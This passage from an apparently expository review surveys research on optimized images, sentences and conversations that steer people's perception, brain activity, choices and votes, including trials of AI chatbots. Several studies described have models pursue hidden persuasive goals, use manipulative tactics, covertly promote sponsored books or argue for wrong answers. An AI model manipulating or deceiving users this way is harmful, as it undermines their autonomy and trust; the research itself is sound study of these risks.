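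Eighteen people then came to a laboratory and judged about 500 digits each. The researchers trained a model of each participant and, for each of 18 pairs, generated about 180 images meant to make the two people disagree, for instance by having one answer "3" and the other "7". Compared with images not made for the pair, the share on which the two people split between the intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points, or five or six images per pair. Among those splits, the share in the intended direction rose by about 12%.

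Personal models therefore gave some control over who would see which digit, but they rarely made people disagree when they would otherwise have agreed. Each model learned from only a few hundred of its person's answers, and taste and experience have little effect on how people read digits. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the method to facial expressions, using images that lie between emotions such as fear and surprise. People disagreed about most of these images.

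### Where robust models and people disagree

All these methods depend on how well a model predicts people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the prediction fails. They took four of the best robust classifiers and generated images to which two of them confidently assigned different labels, for example "lion" and "race car". They made the images with a generator trained on photographs, which kept the results object-like, and adjusted its inputs using a gradient-free search.

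Sixty people judged the 1,008 images, with ten people answering for each image. They chose between the two models' answers and rated their confidence. On images built against it, each model predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The majority vote of the other nine people who saw the same image predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. The models also stayed near chance on images where all ten people agreed and on answers that people called certain.

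The average score over the four models was bound to be about 50%, because the two models in each pair always gave opposite answers and people had to pick one of them. One model could still have done well at the expense of the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's probabilities, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the real data no model stood out, so all four were confidently wrong on about half of the images built against them.

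Tests on other models avoid this constraint. When each of the four classifiers judged images built against the other three, it matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust models, which had no part in making the images, matched people 67.3% of the time on average. Pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time on the same images. Models that resisted attacks better did not match people significantly better.

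The search selected these images for disagreement between models, so they are far from typical. Even so, the result helps explain how a robust model can steer people well and still predict their responses badly. Adversarial training constrains a model's outputs only near natural photographs. Gaziv and colleagues went well beyond the size of change used in training but stayed fairly near a photograph, whereas the generated images had no such limit. The searches also had different goals. Raising one model's score for "cat" adds features that people also associate with cats, along with some of the model's errors, while searching for disagreement between two models favours the errors.

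A robust model is thus useful for generating candidate images but poor at predicting which ones will work. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, people shown the targeted images did not choose the target about 40% of the time. Checking each image against independent models would help somewhat, since they agree with people about 67% of the time on these difficult images, but showing it to a few people would help more.

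Better proxies for human vision may already exist. Reznik and colleagues tested only models trained against perturbations that limit the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Gaziv and colleagues had found that images optimized with such models steer people significantly less well than images optimized with models trained under a limit on the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 norm).

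## Brain recordings of responses to optimized images and sentences

Neuroscientists have also optimized images and sentences to change brain activity, which they record with electrodes in monkeys and scanners in people. A recording shows how strongly an input affects a given brain area, and it doesn't depend on how a person interprets a question.

### Encoding models

The proxy in these experiments is an encoding model, which predicts how strongly a neuron or brain area will respond to an input. Researchers usually build one from a network that someone has already trained for another purpose, such as naming objects. They show an animal or a person many images, record the responses, and run the same images through the network. Then they fit a weight to each of the network's internal features, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the recorded response:

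predicted response = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of feature values the network computes for input x, and w is the list of fitted weights. Because the network already supplies the features, about a thousand recorded responses can be enough to fit the weights. A program then searches for inputs with a high predicted response, and the researchers show those inputs to a subject and record again.

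In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo modelled neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey visual system, and generated images to activate particular ones. They modelled 5 to 40 neurons at a time. *Putting vision models to the test*, from MIT News, reported that the target neurons were about 40% more active on average than when the monkeys saw natural images. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) says the comparison used hundreds of naturalistic images. In a harder test, Bashivan's team tried to activate one neuron while keeping activity in its neighbours low. For most neurons, they succeeded with little increase in the others' activity.

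The generated images did not look like natural objects, and the model predicted responses to them with about 54% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for natural images.

### Setting a pattern of activity

In their 2025 experiments on monkeys, Gaziv and colleagues altered ordinary photographs instead of generating images from scratch. They recorded from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognizes objects. They aimed to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at other recorded sites. Each site is the position of one electrode, which usually picks up signals from several neurons.

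Each experiment took two days. On the first day, a monkey saw at least 10,000 photographs, each shown twice, while the researchers recorded from about ten sites. Overnight, they fitted an encoding model based on a robust network and used it to alter a new set of photographs. On the second day, they recorded how the same sites responded to the originals and the altered versions.

The search represented the activity of all the sites as a point in a space with one dimension per site. If u is the direction in which the researchers wanted to move that point, and Δ is the predicted change, then Δ · u is the intended effect and the rest of Δ is a side effect. The search increased the intended effect and heavily penalized side effects above a small threshold.

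The researchers measured both in standard deviations of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. A site's usual range spans about four standard deviations. In three examples that each targeted a single site, activity rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, while the other six sites mostly stayed close to normal. In the first example, the targeted site fired 54 to 294 times per second for the original photographs and 514 times per second on average for the altered ones.

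More complex patterns were harder to produce. Activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about 2.6 times the size of the side effects. Averaging over images raised this ratio to 4.9, because the side effects varied from image to image and partly cancelled out. In a demonstration, the researchers used smartphone photographs to produce the MIT logo, column by column, as a pattern of activity across six sites, and the logo was recognizable in the recordings.

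These averages have limitations. In three of the four experiments with complex patterns, the researchers tested the eight directions that the model rated easiest but only two that it rated hardest. The recordings also missed nearly all of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT cortex, so they can't show what happened in the rest. Each alteration was specific to its photograph, because the model predicted that no fixed perturbation would work on every image. Anyone using the method on a live view would therefore have to know what the viewer was about to see, or compute the change almost instantly.

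### Why a good predictor can fail at control

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether robust networks make better encoding models. They compared an ordinary network with a robust version of the same design. Both predicted monkey neurons' responses to natural images about equally well. The researchers then used each model to make series of 11 versions of a photograph, designed to raise or lower the activity at a recording site in even steps.

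For the robust model, the correlation between intended and recorded activity averaged 0.86 in the first monkey and 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 for the ordinary model. These averages come from only five sites per monkey, though the difference was large in both. The group described a larger experiment, with five monkeys and ten networks, in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025). Reznik and colleagues cite its 2026 paper as showing that adversarially trained models give stronger neural control than ordinary ones.

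Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* how two models can predict brain responses equally well but differ so much in how well they control them. Natural images vary a lot in some features and very little in others, such as certain fine textures. If a feature hardly varies in the images used to fit a model, the model can give it a badly wrong weight without predicting noticeably worse.

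Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, but the model gives a weight of 1 to A and, by mistake, a weight of 5 to feature B. If A typically varies by 1 unit among natural images and B by 0.01, the mistake shifts predictions by only about 0.05 units, so the predictions for natural images are almost perfect. But a search for an image that maximizes the predicted response moves the image in the direction of the weights. Moving one unit in that direction increases B by 0.98 and A by 0.2, so the predicted response rises by 5.1 while the neuron's actual response rises by 0.2.

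The theory fits the group's experimental results, in which models that failed at control tended to add fine-grained patterns that had little effect on neurons. Some of these models could still predict which images made with other models would work, so they could be useful as independent checks.

Tiny changes to an image can also fool encoding models. McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, fitted models based on neural networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs. All the models predicted responses to new photographs well. But when the researchers changed pixel values by at most 3 levels out of 255, too little for anyone to notice, the predictions often changed dramatically. Adversarial training made the models more resistant to such changes but less accurate on the brain data. Basing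 each prediction on fewer of the network's features improved resistance without reducing accuracy.

McNeal and colleagues expected the brain's real responses to stay about the same under such small changes, but their abstract reports no scans of people viewing the altered images. The expectation is reasonable but not always safe, since Gaziv and colleagues found nearly invisible alterations that strongly changed the activity of monkey neurons. Their model often correctly predicted which patterns would be easier to produce but overestimated the size of the effects, so predicted responses still need to be checked against recordings.

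### Optimized images and sentences in human brain scans

Experiments on people mostly use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. It averages over many thousands of neurons, so it can test control of a brain area but not of single cells. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* describes using an encoding model to guide an image generator. In 12 new participants, the generated images activated the targeted visual areas more selectively than natural images did.

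Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the method to text. The language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, that support understanding and producing language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers fitted an encoding model to predict the network's average response to a sentence from the internal features of GPT2-XL, an early language model. They then ranked about 1.8 million existing sentences by predicted response and selected the 250 highest and 250 lowest.

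Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. The network's response was 85.7% stronger for the "drive" sentences than for the original ones, and 97.5% weaker for the "suppress" sentences. For four more people, who read the sentences grouped by type, the increase was only 12.9% and the decrease 56.6%. The direction of the effect was the same in both designs, but its size depends on how the experiment presents the sentences. Percentage changes can also look large when the baseline response is small. In the first design, the increase was about 0.27 standard deviations of the responses to single sentences, and the decrease was about 0.29.

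The study included only seven people, too few to show much about how individuals differ. But it does show that a model fitted to some people's brain responses can select sentences that have the intended effect on other people's. For single sentences, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.43. The researchers estimated that measurement noise and differences between people would limit even a perfect model to 0.62.

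Typical drive sentences were "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Notice how you reacted to WTF." Suppress sentences were plain, like "We were sitting on the couch." Ratings from a large online sample helped explain the difference. The network responded more to surprising and unusual sentences, and less to ones that were easy to picture. The response was strongest for sentences that were moderately grammatical and plausible, and weaker for both ordinary sentences and near-nonsense.

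The researchers also tried a more powerful search, which used gradients to rewrite a random sentence instead of choosing an existing one. In two people, sentences rewritten to raise the response increased it by 57%, but sentences rewritten to lower it failed to do so. Many of the rewritten sentences resembled lists of words, which were absent from the data used to fit the encoding model. Searching only among real sentences had kept the inputs closer to text for which the model could predict responses.

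### From neural activity to perception and belief

Yuan and colleagues tested how the same altered images affected monkeys' neurons and people's judgements. They altered photographs of human faces to look like monkey faces, allowing a root-mean-square change of up to 28 levels out of 255. One of their methods used an encoding model fitted to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey. This method changed each human face until the model predicted a pattern of activity close to the average pattern for monkey faces.

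The researchers then recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which kind of face the animal was looking at. It was right about 98% of the time for unaltered faces. It labelled 19% of the most heavily altered human faces as monkey faces. People who saw these images online, for at least a second each, called them monkey faces 64% of the time. Blurring the images or adding noise produced that answer at most 14% of the time.

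So the recordings from monkeys would have badly underestimated the effect on people. The gap could come from species differences, the monkeys' shorter viewing time (100 milliseconds), or how the classifier divided up the activity. Still, images that moved the neurons' activity further toward the target pattern tended to fool more people.

The encoding model was the best method for making people see a monkey face in a human one. But blending in a photograph of a real face worked better for turning random noise into a human face, and people answered "face" 94% of the time at the largest change. Images optimized to fool 14 ordinary classifiers had almost no effect on the neurons or the people.

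In the 2025 experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, the altered images may have changed brain activity more than perception. Activity at the target sites often went beyond its natural range, yet the researchers could hardly see the alterations. They suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same visual experience. However, they judged visibility by eye and left tests of perception to future work. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze on a dot, so it is unknown whether they saw any difference.

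Activity in higher visual areas can affect what an animal reports. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose where to electrically stimulate the cortex of two monkeys, and the stimulation changed the animals' choices in a visual recognition task. But an electrode and an altered photograph produce different patterns of activity across the brain, so this result can't replace a behavioural test of the photographs.

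These studies provide even less evidence about belief, because none of them asked people whether they accepted a claim. A reader has to understand a sentence to reject it, so the language network can respond strongly to a sentence the reader disbelieves. Tuckute and colleagues found almost no relation between how exciting people rated a sentence and how strongly the network responded to it. The sentences that produced the strongest responses were mostly odd fragments that contained little to believe.

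## Experiments that steer choices and actions

Optimized inputs can also target what people do. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained one neural network to imitate people playing simple computer games and a second to steer the first. They then used the second network on real players.

### A trained opponent in three games

The imitator is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one round to the next. After each round it receives the player's last choice, the reward and whatever appeared on the screen, then outputs a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers trained it on records of ordinary play to give high probabilities to the choices people had made, then froze its weights. It has the same role as a vision model in the image experiments.

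The second network, the adversary, learned by reinforcement, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. It set the rewards or the images that the imitator received, and it scored whenever the imitator behaved as intended. An early reward affects many later choices, so the adversary had to learn whole sequences. Learning them took far more practice than human players could have provided. In two of the three games, the imitator also tracked each real player's choices during the final test and passed its internal state to the adversary.

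In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares, if any, would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The researchers trained the imitator on 484 earlier players and tested the adversary on 157 new ones. The new players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

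The method works because players see only the result for the square they chose. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square repeatedly. Once a player had settled on it, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back, so the adversary put a reward on the other square in the next round.

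Players who preferred the target were responding sensibly to what they could see, and the preference didn't have to cost them money. Anyone who stuck to one square would earn 25 cents, whichever square it was, and someone choosing at random could expect the same. The experiment therefore shows that control over feedback can create a preference between two equally good options, but not that it can lead people to choose a clearly worse one.

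A good proxy was essential, as in the image experiments. The adversary brought the imitator of human players to the target 76.4% of the time, slightly more often than it did people. An adversary trained instead on Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, brought the imitator to the target only 58.1% of the time.

Players also differ in how easily they can be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues modelled choices in this game and the next with much smaller networks. They classed 36% of people as resistant, and these people had hardly leaned toward either option to begin with. Ordinary behaviour predicted susceptibility fairly well (a correlation of −0.60), so someone with logs of normal play could identify the easier targets in advance.

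The second game tests self-control. Players see 350 shapes, press the space bar for the common kind and hold back for the rare kind, which makes up 10%. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and had no information about the individual player. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people make errors more often. This raised errors by almost a quarter, but only by about two in 350 trials.

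In the third game, a human investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries to play the trustee:

- **Maximum profit.** Tested on 209 people, this adversary earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. It made generous repayments early, especially to cautious investors, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.
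- **Equal earnings.** Tested on 155 people, this one left a significantly smaller gap between the two players than random repayment did.

Here the profit-seeking adversary steered people against their own interests, since they kept sending money to a trustee that was returning less of it. Each unit was worth one cent.

### Policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied decisions closer to everyday life. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two food supplements. About a third only read one-sided cards. Another third talked with a model that was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive (non-explicit steering). The rest talked with a model that was given a hidden goal and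 told to use manipulative tactics (explicit steering).

Participants then faced two choices that appeared to have real consequences. Those in the policy task could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. Those in the other tasks could ask to consult an adviser. In the investment task they could also stake a bonus of about $1 on their plan, and in the supplement task they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so only afterwards.

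The paper's counts give these rates:

| Outcome | Cards only | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
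| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The switching rows cover people who started on the side opposed to the message. The strengthening rows cover everyone else and count those who moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

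Both versions of the model had larger effects than the cards on all the belief measures in policy and finance, on petitions, and on staking the bonus. Their effects on donations and requests for an adviser did not differ significantly from those of the cards. In health, explicit steering made more people switch than the cards did, but non-explicit steering strengthened fewer preferences.

The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health, possibly because its safety training limited what it would say. For these reasons, the experiment does not show that people are harder to influence about health.

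The researchers always offered participants a petition that matched their final view, and counted signatures for the side the model had promoted. More people ended on that side after talking with the model, so more were offered that side's petition, and signatures could have risen even if the conversation made nobody more willing to act.

The extra manipulative cues under explicit steering may have made little difference in the policy domain because different tactics had opposite effects. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting.

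Measurement error may also hide a relationship. Another language model counted the cues. It was 95% accurate on clear cases but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues in real conversations only for policy, where the two versions had similar effects. Explicit steering did significantly better on one finance measure and both health measures, so manipulative instructions sometimes help.

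Results also differed by country. Indian participants were less likely than others to strengthen their views on policy and health, but more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice. This comparison combines all three conditions, so it reflects differences between the samples rather than the AI's effect on them.

### Petitions and the gap between attitude and action

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite two studies, one on petitions and one on shopping, as evidence that AI can lead people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used eight real British petitions at a time, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults. Models instructed to get a signature without revealing that aim talked with participants for about seven minutes. A signature counted only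 if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form.

Conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. People also gave the sponsoring organization about 8 pence more from their bonus. When they had raised money for it, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money there instead of switching it to another charity. In a task that took effort, where each click earned the organization 3 pence, they made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and that effect depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

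The researchers compared which versions of the persuader did best at changing attitudes with which did best at changing actions. The correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second experiment. These figures alone are weak evidence because, with so few points, the 95% intervals (about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79) are wide enough to include a fairly strong relationship.

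The randomized comparison of prompts is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive prompts. The effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. Other strategies asked people to plan exactly when and how they would act, or led them through a series of small commitments.

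An exploratory analysis suggests why the two outcomes differ. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition has little to learn from another fact about it, but may still need a reason to sign the petition now. Campaigners distinguish persuasion, which changes people's views, from mobilization, which gets supporters to act.

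These correlations are across versions of the persuader, not across individuals, so they do not show whether a person whose mind changes also becomes more likely to sign. They do mean that a developer who chooses a prompt by measuring opinions may not get the one that best produces action, and that a safety test based only on opinions could miss a model that is good at getting people to act.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot

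In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A program randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Results were similar across the five leading models that served as shopping assistants.

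| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The chat format alone made no significant difference, so most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not significant, though the researchers ran the labelled condition a few weeks later with new participants. When the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, only 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias. When it was told to hide its intent, 14.6% did.

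People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the model added caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly. These tactics were not randomly assigned, so some other feature of the conversations may explain the pattern. If the tactics did cause the choices, people would have had trouble noticing, because a dull description of a book gives no sign that the book could have been described more appealingly.

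After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that steered participants were truly convinced, because people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have given up their books more readily. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the catalogue's average price was $7.40, which suggests they didn't value their choices much. Because sponsorship was random, a promoted book was also usually about as suitable as the alternatives, so the chatbot was often influencing a choice that the participant cared little about.

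### What small stakes can show

Some of these actions were small but real. Campaigns want petition signatures with working email addresses, and many purchases are no more consequential than choosing an e-book. The experiments are direct evidence about such actions, although participants were paid for their attention. The games and invented supplements are better suited to testing whether a method can work at all.

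Few of the studies varied the stakes, and the results don't form a clear pattern. In the first petition experiment, the bonus ranged from 50 pence to £4. Conversation raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus overall and by 12 pence, or roughly 4%, for bonuses of £2 or £4. Over that narrow range, the effect grew almost in proportion to the bonus. In a pilot for the book study, raising the cash alternative from $1 to $2 led nearly everyone to give up the book. In the tests by Akbulut and colleagues, explicit steering affected petitions more than donations, but in finance it affected staking money more than asking for an adviser.

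A single conversation with a chatbot should have less influence on larger decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment, because people usually have days to think, others to ask and a stronger reason to check what the chatbot says. On the other hand, a real seller could promote the products most likely to appeal to each customer instead of random ones, and could talk to the same customer many times.

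Experiments can't fully settle this, because it would be unethical for researchers to talk people into ruinous investments. King cautions that people may behave differently outside Google DeepMind's studies. The company has an exploratory risk threshold for harmful manipulation and is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

In the Save the Children experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If influence usually fades like this, people can reconsider decisions they make repeatedly, and the greatest danger lies in large, one-time decisions that they can't reverse. None of these experiments included such a decision.

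## Randomized trials of AI conversation against human persuaders

Most of the persuasion trials described so far compared AI with information cards, a search engine or a chat about something else. They show that a chatbot can influence people, but not whether it does so better than a person with the same goal. An AI that only matches human persuaders would mainly make persuasion cheaper, while one that outperforms them would expose people to stronger influence than campaigners and salespeople could exert before. Early trials found little difference between AI and human persuaders, but in the largest and most recent ones AI was clearly more persuasive.

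### Debates, quizzes and a pooled estimate

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a political or social question for about ten minutes. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

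When GPT-4 had personal facts about a participant, the odds of higher agreement with the opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no such facts. This means that, where the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 1.81 / 2.81 = 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could be due to chance. The paper originally reported that the facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected comparison falls just short of significance (P = 0.07), so the trial does not establish that personalization helped.

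The researchers also limited GPT-4 by telling it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the human opponents wrote more than it did.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Other researchers cite this study under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, one of its lead authors. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a program randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the promoted answer.

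| Share of correct answers | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Overall, people chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was larger when the promoted answer was wrong. This doesn't mean that AI is especially good at deception, because most people could answer correctly on their own, which left less room for a truthful persuader to raise accuracy than for a deceptive one to lower it.

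Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to accept Claude's wrong answers. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before such an experience to 60.5% after it, while compliance with human persuaders barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. This exploratory analysis suggests that people who catch an AI in an error may trust it less. Such errors are easier to catch in a quiz than in a conversation about tax policy.

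A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, produced a weaker result. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers, and the comparison used human data from the first experiment.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies published by May 2025, including these two. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 comparisons between AI and people. AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

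That average covers very different experiments. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message instead of having a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Nearly half of the participants came from one study that compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. About 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model and topic, AI's performance relative to people was 0.49 standard deviations better in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated six parameters from 12 results, so their statistical model could easily have fitted noise, as they acknowledge.

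### Elections and campaign advertisements

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters during three national elections, but did not compare them with human persuaders. In the American trial, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The largest American shift reported in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) was 3.9 points toward Harris among likely Trump voters.

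The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The table shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with an AI that supported that candidate.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in intended votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 points |
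| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These figures compare people who talked with opposing AIs, so they combine movement toward a candidate with movement away. Intended votes for Carney were only 5.0 points higher after a conversation with the pro-Carney AI than before it. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they reported their intentions instead of casting a vote.

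Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one point. That figure isn't directly comparable with the results of Lin and colleagues, because the voters, elections and methods differ. An experiment that randomly assigns people to an advertisement or a chatbot avoids this problem.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with advertisements as part of two experiments with 19,145 people and seven recent models. Only the first experiment had an advertisement condition that worked, and only for one of its two issues, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that they should be, and others discussed the proposal with one of four models. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

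The other issue was the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and reweighted it to match their new participants. The advertisement's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Their second experiment tested newer models but no advertisement. Averaged over both issues, the effects ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

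The chatbots were more persuasive per person reached, but each person also spent more time with them. A typical conversation in the first experiment had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, far more than fit in a one-minute video. A campaign can show a short advertisement to millions of people who would never agree to such a conversation.

### Debaters and canvassers

Unlike the trials above, the four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026 tested AI against people who persuade for a living or compete at it. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three concerned ten British policy proposals. A program randomly assigned each arriving participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation had six turns and lasted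 14 minutes.

The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people recruited online to competitors in world debating championships. The experts could research their issues in advance and competed for £1,000 cash bonuses.

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited online | 8.2 |
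| Tournament winners | 87 | Won a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About five practice conversations with real participants | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Practice and feedback from a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations (median); issues seven days ahead | 5.9 |

The figures for debaters compare each group with the AI in its own experiment, so small differences from the other rows mean little. The canvassers, who came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour, raised agreement by 6.9 points compared with the neutral chat. The AI raised it by nearly twice as much.

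No individual human persuader did better than the AI's average. The researchers estimated that persuaders within a group typically differed by only about 0.7 points. By that estimate, even an unusually good debater would fall well short of the AI.

AI was also better at getting people to switch sides. Among participants who began opposed, 24% to 34% (depending on the group) ended in support after talking with a human persuader, compared with the 48% reported earlier for AI. AI's advantage appeared in 45 of 49 subgroups. It was still 6.0 points in the conversations where human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, values or listening rather than facts.

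Some participants left after being matched with a partner but before giving a final opinion. In the first two experiments, fewer left in the AI and neutral conditions than in the human ones. This could distort the comparison if, for example, the people who left were especially hard to persuade. The researchers calculated the worst-case distortion, and AI was still more persuasive than humans after allowing for it.

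### Coaching the people and slowing the AI

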